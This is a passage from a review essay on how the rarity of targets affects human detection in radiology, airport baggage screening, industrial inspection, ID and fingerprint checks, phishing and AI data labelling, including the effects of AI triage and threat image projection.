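However, the ratings moved in the opposite direction from the low-prevalence effect. Readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare. If they had reported every image above a fixed rating, they would have found more disease and raised more false alarms at low prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe call the reanalysis consistent with a criterion shift, which is true only in the sense that the ratings shifted. The direction of the shift is evidence against the idea that experts always become more cautious when abnormalities are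 rare. Boone and colleagues report this direction correctly in a table but reverse it in their text.

Gur and colleagues had thought it intuitive that readers would give higher ratings when disease was common. A slightly suspicious X-ray may stand out more after a long run of normal ones. This would resemble the experiments without feedback in which people widened a category as its members became rare. Nobody told the readers how prevalence varied, so they also had less reason to adjust deliberately. Confidence ratings may not predict what a radiologist would do with a patient, because she can be more suspicious of an image and still decide against further tests.

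The chest study covered prevalences of 2 to 28%, so it can't show what happens at the 50% prevalence researchers often use in tests. Boone and colleagues searched the medical literature up to March 2010 and found only three studies that had varied prevalence, two of which were Gur's original experiment and its reanalysis. In the third, six readers looked for blood clots in the arteries of the lungs, and their hit rate rose from 60% to 75% when prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, also cites an experiment in which people detected fewer wrist fractures when fractures were less common. Experts therefore seem to show the effect in some tasks but not others, and chest X-rays have provided some of the weakest evidence for it.

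Radiologists may also care more about some targets than others. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had radiologists and novices search medical images for three types of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%. The novices missed the three types about equally often, but the radiologists missed the most common type more often than the rarer ones. Perhaps the radiologists prioritized lesions they knew were dangerous, or the common lesion was harder for them to distinguish from normal tissue. Either way, expertise changes how people search as well as how accurate they are.

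Experts can also miss something conspicuous when they are looking for something else. Wolfe describes an experiment in which he and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan while 24 radiologists searched for small white lung nodules. Only four reported the gorilla, which was large and dark and appeared in five slices of the scan. The experiment had no condition in which gorillas were common, so it doesn't measure an effect of prevalence. But it shows why a radiologist's hit rate for planted nodules could be a poor guide to her chance of noticing an unexpected abnormality in the same scan.

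### When radiologists do better in the clinic

Other comparisons of laboratory and clinic had the opposite result to the mammography study. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. They performed significantly better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory. According to Boone and colleagues, the radiologists had a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate in the clinic, even though about 25% of the laboratory cases were abnormal. An earlier study of 27 mammogram readers, also with 25% prevalence in the test, had a similar result.

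If rarity were the only important difference, the radiologists should have found more cancers in the laboratory. The laboratory's disadvantages may have outweighed the benefit of higher prevalence. Boone and colleagues suggest that readers may take less care when their answers have no consequences, and that they may be tired because research sessions often take place outside working hours. Radiologists in the clinic may also know more about the patient, although a meta-analysis found that such information has only a small effect.

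The way researchers choose cases could also make readers look more accurate in the clinic than in the laboratory. A cancer often enters a hospital's records because a radiologist found it. If most of a study's cancers are ones that its own readers detected, the clinical hit rate on these cases will be close to 100%, which is hard to match in the laboratory. Similarly, choosing normal cases that the same readers had correctly passed would make the clinical false-alarm rate look too low. The size of this bias depends on how many of the readers' clinical errors the researchers also include. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe avoided the problem by choosing their 100 cases before their 14 radiologists read any of them.

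The insertion study is therefore the more convincing comparison of hit rates, despite its small size. But the conflicting results are a good reason not to use its 18-point gap as a general correction for laboratory tests. A radiologist might do better in a test because cancers are common, or worse because she is tired and no patient depends on her. Which effect is larger could differ between hospitals, and even between two tests at the same hospital.

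A study in Sydney was more favourable to tests. Researchers built ten test sets, each matched to one reader, from 200 mammographic examinations. They compared the readers' original clinical reports with later test readings in the clinic and in a laboratory. A news summary gives their conclusion in its title, *Test set mammography data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting*. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which assesses how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. Two readings could agree well on this measure even if the hit rate was much higher in one of them. A test may therefore help identify which radiologists need more training but still give a wrong estimate of how many cancers they miss.

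PERFORMS, a programme that tests people who read mammograms, uses a set in which 22% of the cases contain cancer, according to Boone and colleagues. This makes testing practical, because a set of 100 cases includes 22 cancers rather than none or one. But cancer is more than 50 times as common in the set as in ordinary screening, so a good score shouldn't be read as the share of cancers that someone finds at work.

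### When software changes what radiologists see

The prevalence of a disease in a set of images can depend on how the images are sorted, as well as on how common the disease is. In AI triage, software estimates how suspicious each image is and sorts the images before a radiologist reads them. If the software works well, prevalence is higher in the suspicious group and lower in the rest.

Removing more than half of the normal mammograms from radiologists' work can still leave cancer far rarer than in a test with 50% prevalence. Suppose software sorts mammograms from 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, and puts 6,000 of the mammograms in a low-risk group that contains two cancers. Radiologists then read only the other 4,000, which contain 38. Prevalence more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.95%, but cancer is still about as rare as it was in the clinic where radiologists missed 30% of the planted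 cancers.

Software that selects a much smaller group can have a larger effect. If it flags 200 of 10,000 mammograms, and those 200 contain 30 of the 40 cancers, prevalence is 15% in the flagged group and 0.1% in the rest. An ideal observer would require a likelihood ratio about four times as high to report cancer in the unflagged group as when reading all the mammograms together. The ten cancers left in that group may also be unusually hard to see, since the software failed to flag them. A hospital that asks radiologists to check the unflagged cases should therefore be cautious about assuming that they will catch most of the cancers the software misses.

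These calculations give the prevalence in each group but don't predict how radiologists will respond to it. If flagged and unflagged images arrive in separate batches, radiologists can learn from experience that cancers are more common in one batch. If the images are mixed, they have to rely on a label that changes from case to case, and laboratory experiments suggest that people often don't adjust fully to such labels. Feedback also affects how people respond to prevalence, as it did for the experts in the blood-cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Radiologists who learn the outcomes of only a few of their cases may therefore keep their old criterion for some time after a hospital introduces triage.

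People may stop searching the parts of an image that software leaves unmarked, so software that usually works can make its own mistakes harder for people to correct. Kunar studied this with computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas. In earlier experiments, she and colleagues had found that correct marks helped people detect cancers, but people missed many more when the software marked the wrong place or nothing at all.

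In the 2022 experiments, volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong area in 20 cases and did not mark the other 20. When people had to search each image before seeing the marks, they missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared immediately, with no increase in false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks after their own search, they did so on only 34% of trials, so they lost much of the possible benefit.

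Searching first may not always solve the problem. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people examined less of an image on their first look when they knew that software would check it afterwards. Her own volunteers were students without radiological training, and the experiment used only four cancers, which she pasted repeatedly onto normal mammograms. Radiologists might rely on the marks less, or learn to rely on them more after months of seeing them work. Kunar also points out that developers usually test such software on sets with many cancers, although people search differently when cancers are rare. A trial therefore needs to test radiologists and the software together at a realistic prevalence, and to measure how often the radiologists find cancers that the software doesn't mark.

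## Baggage screeners, factory inspectors and other professional checkers

Most participants in the laboratory imitations of airport luggage screening were volunteers who lost nothing by missing a weapon. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested people with more at stake. They gave a simulated baggage search to 125 new US Transportation Security Administration officers as part of their final evaluation after training.

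### New officers at their final evaluation

The officers searched five blocks of bags. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half contained a threat and the officers received full feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again. The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than when threats were rare. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and were more willing to answer "present".

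These officers had just learned what weapons look like in an X-ray and had good reason to concentrate, so a lack of knowledge or effort is unlikely to explain why they missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare. The effect appeared even though the officers got no feedback while threats were rare. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also found it in a luggage search they ran without feedback in 2009.

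The order of the blocks makes the cause less certain. The fourth block differed from the first three in feedback as well as prevalence, and every officer had already practised on three blocks before reaching it. Practice could also have helped in the fifth block. But practice should mainly make people better at telling weapons from harmless objects, and there is no obvious reason it would make them more willing to answer "present". The more lenient criterion therefore suggests that the officers carried over some of what they had learned while threats were common. The experiment can't show how long this lasts, because they searched only one more block.

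### Working screeners over an hour

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reprints a European experiment that Buser first published with Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger in 2020. In it, 71 working screeners, with two years' experience on average and up to 12, searched X-ray images of bags for an hour on each of two days, three to five weeks apart. One bag in two contained a gun, knife or bomb on one day, and one in eight on the other. About half of the screeners started with each condition, to keep the order from biasing the comparison.

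The screeners found a smaller share of the weapons when one bag in eight contained one. They also raised fewer false alarms and spent less time on each image. The experiment shows that working screeners adjust to prevalence, but it can't show how many weapons they miss at a checkpoint, because weapons are far rarer than one bag in eight at any airport.

Buser and her colleagues chose 50% as the higher prevalence partly because it matches the screeners' training. They announced the prevalence before each session because the screeners were used to 50% in training and certification. Screeners at this airport therefore practise and qualify at the prevalence at which they find the larger share of weapons.

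#### A change in d′ that is probably not real

The measure d′ describes how well screeners can tell bags with weapons from bags without. By the usual formula, it was higher when weapons were rare. Seeing fewer weapons and looking at each image for less time is unlikely to have made the screeners better at recognising weapons. Buser and her colleagues attribute the increase to the evidence varying more in one kind of bag than in the other. The usual formula assumes equal variation, so d′ can seem to rise when screeners only start to need more evidence before reporting a weapon.

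If only the criterion moves, the z values of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate change together along a straight line. The slope of the line, s, is the spread of the evidence from weapon-free bags divided by the spread from bags with a weapon. The formula for d′ assumes that s is 1. In this experiment it was about 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89. A measure called dₐ allows for the unequal spreads:

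dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

When s is 1, this is the ordinary d′.

The correction is sensible, but it means the experiment can't test whether rarity changed discriminability. Buser and her colleagues estimated s from the change between the two prevalences by assuming that rarity moved only the criterion, so the average dₐ has to come out about the same at both prevalences. Support for their reading comes from Sterchi and colleagues, who had found slopes of about 0.6 by asking people to be stricter or more lenient, and again from confidence ratings. Neither method relies on changing prevalence.

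#### Tiredness or adjustment

Rules on screening time are designed mainly to guard against declining attention. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, European Union law limits continuous viewing of X-ray images to 20 minutes, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. In an experiment, half of the screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the rest worked for an hour without one. Neither group's performance declined, but those without breaks reported more distress, which might matter over months of work.

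The criterion did change over the hour. Between the first and second 20 minutes, false alarms rose when weapons were common and fell when they were rare. Screeners who flag fewer bags as a shift goes on may therefore be getting used to how rarely weapons appear, rather than getting tired. An earlier four-hour study by Ghylin and colleagues fits this explanation, because hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth while a measure of discriminability held steady.

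The screeners were told the prevalence at the start, and the first measurement covered 20 minutes of searching, which also gave them plenty of experience of it. Because this design can't separate the effect of instructions from that of experience, Buser goes too far in concluding that instructions alone were not enough to produce the low-prevalence effect.

Speed may be a greater risk than the length of a session. In a later four-month trial at an airport, Buser and her colleagues let one group of screeners work for up to an hour. The hit rate fell with time only when screeners viewed many images per minute. Meuter and Lacherez had reported the same pattern in 2016. In their study, the hit rate fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images per minute. Both teams measured hit rates with fictional weapons that software inserted into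 images of real bags.

Screeners can also reject a bag because they are unsure, which a laboratory "present" answer doesn't capture. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a screener may reject a bag without having seen anything suspicious, because too many objects overlap to rule out a weapon. Colleagues then search it by hand. This safeguard is useful, but it only works if the screener notices that part of the image is unreadable, and someone who gives up early may not.

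### Factory inspection

Researchers studied how rarity affects industrial inspection well before they studied it in airport screening. In 1968 Douglas Harris reported an experiment that varied the share of defective items from 16% down to 0.25%, and accuracy fell as defects became rarer. A year later, Fox and Haslegrave reported that inspectors were more efficient when defects were more likely.

In 1973 Colin Drury and J. L. Addison published a study of inspectors in a glass factory, where the share of faulty items rose and fell with production. The study is closer to real work than an experiment would be, but it is weaker evidence about rarity itself, because a furnace that produces more faults than usual may also produce worse ones, which are easier to see. The inspectors' hit rate could then rise with the fault rate even if they searched in the same way.

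Drury's work also anticipated the two-threshold model of visual search. Buser traces the division of inspection into a search and a decision to a 1978 model by Spitz and Drury. Better lighting or a fixed scanning route might help inspectors who overlook a scratch, while those who see it and judge it acceptable need a clearer definition of a defect.

In a 2015 study, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories measured how well inspectors check precision parts for US nuclear weapons. The 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the 80% she gives as the industry average, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. Everyone inspected the same set of parts, so the study measured accuracy at only one defect rate and can't show whether inspectors miss more defects when defects are rarer.

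The 85% detection rate should be treated with caution because the inspectors also rejected 35% of good parts. By the standard formulas, these rates give a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.33, so the inspectors leaned towards rejecting parts. A factory that makes 1,000 parts, ten of them defective, would scrap nearly 350 good parts to catch eight or nine bad ones. Few factories would tolerate that for long. If the same inspectors rejected only 5% of good parts and their d′ stayed the same, they would catch about 41% of the defective ones. See noted that the scrap rate was unusually high for visual inspection. The inspectors may always have been this strict about weapon parts, or they may have been stricter because they knew someone was testing them.

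### Faces, fingerprints and emails

Rarity also seems to matter when people compare a face with a photograph, even though they aren't searching an image for an object or a flaw, as in the earlier tasks. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger had people judge whether two photographs, taken about a year and a half apart on average, showed the same person. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched than when 50% were.

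The effect persisted when people could correct their answers, and when they could look at the faces a second time. We would expect this if the errors came from judgement rather than hasty key presses. However, Papesh and colleagues later found the effect only when people received feedback.

Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) point out in *You shall not pass* that few people show a guard someone else's ID, so ID checkers work at low prevalence all the time. In three later experiments, security professionals missed rare fake IDs much as other people did, and neither their length of experience nor their training predicted their performance.

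In fingerprint comparison, the harm depends on whether matches or non-matches are rare. Bethany Growns and Jeff Kukucka found that the share of matching pairs affected both misses and false alarms. An examiner who sees few matches is more likely to miss one that would identify a suspect. If nearly all the pairs she sees match, she is more likely to declare a match between prints from different people, which could help convict an innocent person. False matches might therefore be a greater concern than missed ones for a laboratory that receives mostly prints from strong suspects.

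In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested for the effect in a simulated clerical job. Volunteers handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock called this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that blocks most attacks makes people worse at catching those that get through.

Such a filter can still reduce the total number of successful attacks. The size of the effect is also uncertain. At the 1% attack rate, each person received three attacks, so their hit rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Sawyer and Hancock say accuracy falls along a logarithmic curve, but they tested only three attack rates, so many curves would fit about equally well.

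### People who label rare events for AI training

Companies that train image-recognition software often pay people to label the training images. If labellers miss rare cases, the software may learn to miss them too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues first looked at whether combining several people's labels solves the problem.

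In one experiment, later reanalysed, students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or not. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote among seven students did slightly worse. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, but it increases errors when most people get the answer wrong. The increase should be small here, because seven independent voters would miss about 52% if every blast were equally hard. The more serious problem is that six extra labels per image didn't improve the result.

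The students got no feedback in the main part of this experiment, but they were told what share of each block was blasts. In the later blood-cell study by Lyu and colleagues, people without feedback showed no significant change. Telling the students the share may therefore have had the effect that feedback has in other experiments, although they had also practised with feedback beforehand.

#### More blasts among the images with feedback

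Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images in each contest had known answers. Users received feedback on these, and their scores on them decided the prizes. The other two thirds stood in for the new images a company would want labelled, and 20% of these were blasts for every user. Among the images with known answers, 20% were blasts for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered "yes" or "no", and others gave the probability that the cell was a blast. The analysis covered 290 people, in four groups of 67 to 75.

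When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the new images and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the other cells. When 50% of the feedback images showed blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Blasts were equally common among the new images in both conditions, so the feedback images must have caused the change.

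This could have happened in at least two ways. Users who saw more blasts among the feedback images also saw more overall, about 30% instead of 20%, and may have adjusted to that. Or they may have changed their criterion to win prizes, which depended only on the feedback images. For someone who wanted to win and treated both errors as equally bad, the likelihood ratio required to call an image a blast was 4 when 20% of the feedback images were blasts and 1 when 50% were. A company that just wants fewer misses can use the method either way, but if the rewards are responsible, adding targets without changing the scoring might do much less.

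#### Correcting the labels afterwards

The other remedy leaves the labellers alone and adjusts their answers. A probability p becomes f(p) by the formula

ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Epping and colleagues chose α and β to make the answers fit the images with known labels as well as possible. A positive β raises every probability, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them. They did this first for each person, then again for the average of nine people's answers. These are the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts:

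| Source of the label | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, before any correction | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, after correcting that person's answers | about 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people's probabilities, corrected individually and as a group | about 9% | about 3% |
| Software trained on nine people's yes-or-no answers | 24% | not much different from the labels |

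Correcting each person's answers separately made the misses worse, because a well-calibrated probability for a doubtful cell should be low when only a fifth of cells are blasts, and anything under 50% counted as "no". But when nine people each give a cell a modest probability, their combined evidence can be strong. In one example, about three quarters of the cells with an average probability between 29% and 43% were blasts.

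As long as α is positive, the group correction keeps the cells in the same order, so it affects misses and false alarms in the same way as lowering the 50% cutoff for the average. The labellers had given enough evidence to find most of the blasts, but a badly placed cutoff wasted much of it. This fits a criterion shift very well, but the remedy requires people who give probabilities, several opinions on every case and a set of cases with known answers. It also can't recover a target that everyone overlooked. The labellers had little to search here because they judged one cell at a time.

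A prevalence of 20% is also higher than a company would call rare. The correction might be less reliable at 1%, because even a large set of checked images from ordinary work would contain few blasts for estimating α and β.

### When the common cases suffer instead

In learning to defer, software labels the easy cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that such software tends to pass on a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in its training data. In one set of chest X-rays, just over 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software passed on about a tenth of the test images, it included 38 to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. People would therefore see the condition in a larger share of the images they read than if they read every image.

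Pesenti and colleagues also tested for the low-prevalence effect by asking 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without feedback. Depending on the group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth. People correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they were common. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were common. Both results are the reverse of the low-prevalence effect.

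They suggest that people expected a fairly even mix and grew suspicious after giving the same answer many times, as students do when the correct answer in a multiple-choice exam is "B" five times in a row. As evidence, they report that in the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. But this would happen even without suspicion. Most long runs are of the common answer, so the answer that ends one is usually the rare one, which is more likely to be wrong because it fits only a tenth of the pictures.

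The overall pattern is still convincing, and it closely resembles the prevalence-induced concept change that Levari and colleagues found, also with ambiguous items and no feedback. People saw six examples of each kind beforehand, which might have led them to expect an even split. The finding is a good reason to measure how people handle deferred cases before assuming which kind they will miss, but it is weak evidence about searches for something as distinct as a gun.

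### Which tasks are affected, and whether expertise helps

In tasks that show the low-prevalence effect, the evidence is often ambiguous and "nothing wrong" is usually the right answer. People can also learn that targets are rare, whether from feedback, from an announcement or from targets clear enough to count. When people don't know this and the category has a vague boundary, as with the galaxies, the effect can disappear or reverse. The target doesn't have to be dangerous or hidden in a cluttered image, since the effect also appears with single cells and pairs of faces. In tasks that require a search, people may also stop too soon.

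Expertise gives limited protection against the low-prevalence effect. Rarity does less harm when d′ is high, so a good screener can miss fewer additional weapons than a poor one, even if both respond to rarity in the same way. But the working screeners, the cytologists and, in the blood-cell study, the experts who received feedback all became less willing to report a target when targets were rarer. Years of checking IDs also gave no measurable protection against missing rare fakes.

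Experience might even strengthen the expectation that nothing is wrong, since someone who has checked 100,000 harmless bags has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. None of these studies followed the same people from their first month to their tenth year, so we don't know whether the criterion keeps rising over a career. In the new officers, it was already high enough to matter by the end of training.

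## Planting targets in routine work to reduce misses and to measure them

If screeners miss weapons because weapons are rare, an airport can plant weapons in bags to make them more common. This also lets the airport count misses, since whoever plants a weapon knows which bag it is in. Many airports use the same planted weapons for both purposes, but the purposes conflict because planting weapons to reduce misses is supposed to change how screeners search, and that change would distort a measurement of how often they usually miss weapons.

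### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection adds X-ray pictures of weapons to images of passengers' real bags while screeners are at work. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a widely used version, in which the software picks a gun, knife or bomb from a library of pictures, then chooses its position and angle in the bag image.

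The software then merges the two pictures. The colour and brightness of an X-ray image depend on the material and density of whatever the beam passes through, so the software has to work out how the weapon would look where it overlaps a laptop or a shoe. It also has to process both pictures the same way, because sharpening the edges of only one would make the weapon stand out.

The screener sees the combined image and decides whether the bag contains a threat. If the screener reports the planted weapon, the machine immediately reveals that it was a projection. The software records each answer, and the airport calculates the share of projected threats that each screener finds. At many European airports, a screener whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

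Instead of merging images, some systems show a ready-made picture of a whole bag with a weapon in it, which somebody can check for realism beforehand. This only works where screeners can't see the real luggage. At a passenger checkpoint, a screener would notice if the screen showed a suitcase while a tray of shoes went past.

*When experience does not promote expertise* points out that feedback on every decision is impossible in real security work, because nobody would need a screener if the right answer were already known. Planting makes feedback possible for the planted bags. In a laboratory search with feedback on every trial, most messages confirm that there was nothing to find. The messages from threat image projection, however, are all about bags that contained a threat, so they should make threats seem more common.

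*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. This is encouraging, but the improvement could have come from more frequent targets, feedback or reduced boredom. Outsiders can't easily investigate further because the US authorities restrict access to the performance data. Laboratory experiments show the effects and drawbacks of planting targets more clearly.

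### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested whether short bursts of bags with frequent weapons would keep people alert to rare ones. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers practised on 300 simulated bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. The experimenters interrupted this search with ten bursts of 40 bags, in which half the bags contained a weapon and volunteers received feedback.

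With the bursts, the share of weapons that people missed was no higher at 2% prevalence than at 50%. But people also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had shifted the criterion without making people better at recognising weapons.

The number of false alarms that such a shift adds depends heavily on d′. In the same group's luggage search without bursts, people found 54% of weapons at 2% prevalence and 80% at 50% prevalence. Suppose bursts raise a searcher's hit rate from 54% to 80% while d′ stays at 2. The false-alarm rate then rises from about 3% to 12%. In 1,000 bags with 20 weapons, that searcher finds about five more weapons and raises about 90 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra weapon. With a d′ of 3, the same improvement in hit rate adds about 13 false alarms in total.

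The bursts also take time. Ten bursts of 40 add 400 bags to every 1,000, and a screener or radiologist with a queue may not have that time. Spacing the bursts further apart would save work, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that the effect wears off within a few dozen cases. The effect can outlast the burst, though. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a carry-over among 803 people judging skin lesions online, and the newly trained airport officers were also more willing to report threats after a block in which threats were common.

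In the experiments with those officers and with cytologists, bursts raised d′ and lowered the criterion, so the extra detections may sometimes come with fewer false alarms than if only the criterion had shifted. Practice could explain some of the gain, at least for the officers.

Frequent targets help only if they are the right kind. Wolfe and colleagues found that people detected more of a rare tool when a different tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. People had many chances to answer "present", so a habit of answering "absent" can't have been the only reason they missed the gun.

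### Fake cases in place of a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested an alternative in which only one person reads each image first. This halves everyone's workload, and planted cases can fill the time saved. The experimenters hoped readers would find more cancers without extra staff.

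The experimenters simulated both procedures with students. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images and harmless lookalikes in another 4%. In the new procedure, the experimenters added enough fake cases to raise the overall prevalence to 44%, and gave feedback only on the fakes. They told the students about the fakes, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists about them. Two more people reviewed the real images that the first reader had marked, and an image counted as positive if either agreed with the first reader.

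In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T against visual noise. The procedure with fakes probably increased the hit rate (odds of about 9 to 1), but it probably increased false alarms too (about 6 to 1). The odds that it improved sensitivity (d′) were only about 3 to 1. It also took considerably longer for the same number of images, with people taking 22.8 seconds on average to answer "absent" instead of 13.5.

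The second experiment used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ showed no sign of improvement. The experimenters judged this false-alarm rate too high and advised against a trial in a clinic.

The comparison is between two whole procedures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fakes. If everyone in both procedures judged independently and was equally willing to say "present", the old procedure, with two first readers and a third to settle disagreements, would produce more positive results, both right and wrong, than the new one, with one first reader and two reviewers, because the single reader's "absent" is final. The new procedure nevertheless produced more of both, so its first readers had probably become considerably more willing to report a target. The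 reviewers may also have judged differently, because the old procedure sent them only disputed images, while the new one sent them every real image that the first reader had marked.

Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so the estimates are rough. A service could plant far fewer cases than these experiments did. It would then have fewer false alarms, but it might also find fewer extra cancers.

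### Probe trials and the kind of target they contain

Threat image projection spreads planted targets through the day instead of grouping them together. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared the two arrangements with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays at 10% prevalence without feedback, once with no added displays and once with 50 extra displays that did come with feedback. For some students, the extra displays came in a single block and half contained a target. For the others, all the extra displays contained a target and were mixed at random among the ordinary ones.

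Students found more of the ordinary targets with either arrangement, and there was no clear difference between the two. False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout. Scattered probes have the practical advantage of letting a supervisor see when someone's performance drops during a shift.

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find something that the probes don't contain. People looked for a T and an O at the same time. Each letter appeared in 15 of 150 ordinary displays, and the experimenters varied how they divided the 50 probes between the two letters. The gain below is the rise in the hit rate, in standard deviations, compared with a block without probes. The middle column counts ordinary displays and probes together.

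| Share of probes that contained the letter | Share of all displays that contained it | Gain in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16, not significant |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

People did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. That letter had become slightly rarer, falling from 10% of all displays to 7.5%, because every probe contained the other letter. This suggests that planted guns may not help screeners find an unfamiliar bomb. But the two letters, T and O, were chosen to be very different from each other. The researchers think that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might make people more alert to weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this.

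An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people helps to explain why the benefit was so specific. With probes, the hit rate rose from 68% to about 76%, and the share of target displays in which people failed to look at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. People examined about the same number of objects before answering "absent" with or without probes, between 16 and 17 out of 24, but they changed which ones they looked at first. If most probes contained an O, for example, they looked at the round letters before the straight ones.

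In the other experiments, people took about 5 to 8% longer to answer "absent" when there were probes, so they may also have searched a little more thoroughly. But if longer searching were the only effect of the probes, people should also have got better at finding the letter that never appeared in them.

In the last experiment, some people got no feedback. They still found more of the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes, but not more of the letter that appeared in 20%. People who got feedback found more of both letters. People miss roughly 30% of probes, and if nobody tells them about a miss, they can't learn from that probe that targets are common.

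Probes look better than bursts or fake tumours because they didn't increase false alarms, but the task offered little chance to make one. False alarms were so rare that the researchers could not calculate d′ or the criterion reliably, so their suggestion that probes improve discriminability remains unproven. In the simulated breast screening, planting targets caused far more false alarms when the targets resembled the background, and real bags and mammograms contain many things that resemble targets. The ordinary targets in the probe task also appeared in 10 to 20% of displays, which is much more often than real targets appear at airports.

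All these methods leave the searcher to decide whether a target is there. Similarity search was meant to avoid that decision, but the low-prevalence effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to judge whether the object they had picked really was a target. For now, planting targets seems to be one of the few remedies that reduce misses in an otherwise ordinary search. It will probably help most with the kinds of target that someone has thought to plant, and the increase in false alarms could be anything from negligible to unacceptable.

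### What a hit rate for projected threats measures

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found an average of 88% of projected threats. At that rate, they would miss about one in eight real weapons, but there are several reasons to think they would miss more.

One problem is that some projected images look fake. In interviews, screeners described weapons that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above neatly packed belongings. Other images looked technically correct but made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where any screener would spot it. Riz à Porta and colleagues then had 51 screeners from the airport rate 600 projected images, with at least 12 screeners rating each one.

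After correction for the extra missed images deliberately included in the sample, 24% of the images appeared to contain an artifact, 26% appeared to show an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these problems. That last share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected into bags. An airport could avoid many unrealistic images by projecting more threats into bags. It would still need to project some into trays, or screeners might come to assume that trays are always safe.

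A screener who recognises a plant gets credit for finding a weapon without having searched for one in the usual way. Even if screeners found all of the 34% of images that looked unrealistic, they must have found about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall, since (88 − 34)/66 is 0.82. The unrealistic-looking images therefore raised this airport's score by at most six percentage points above the hit rate for the realistic-looking ones.

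But even a realistic-looking projection may be easier to find than a real threat. The raters could only report artifacts they were aware of, and most screeners have seldom or never seen a real bomb on an X-ray. Screeners may also get to know the library. The stored threats in the researchers' data had each appeared about 376 times on average at the airport in a year, spread over all its screeners. A terrorist, by contrast, chooses the weapon and the hiding place to defeat the search. If finding one kind of target does little to help screeners find another, the average detection rate for a library of familiar weapons could be much higher than the rate for an unfamiliar one.

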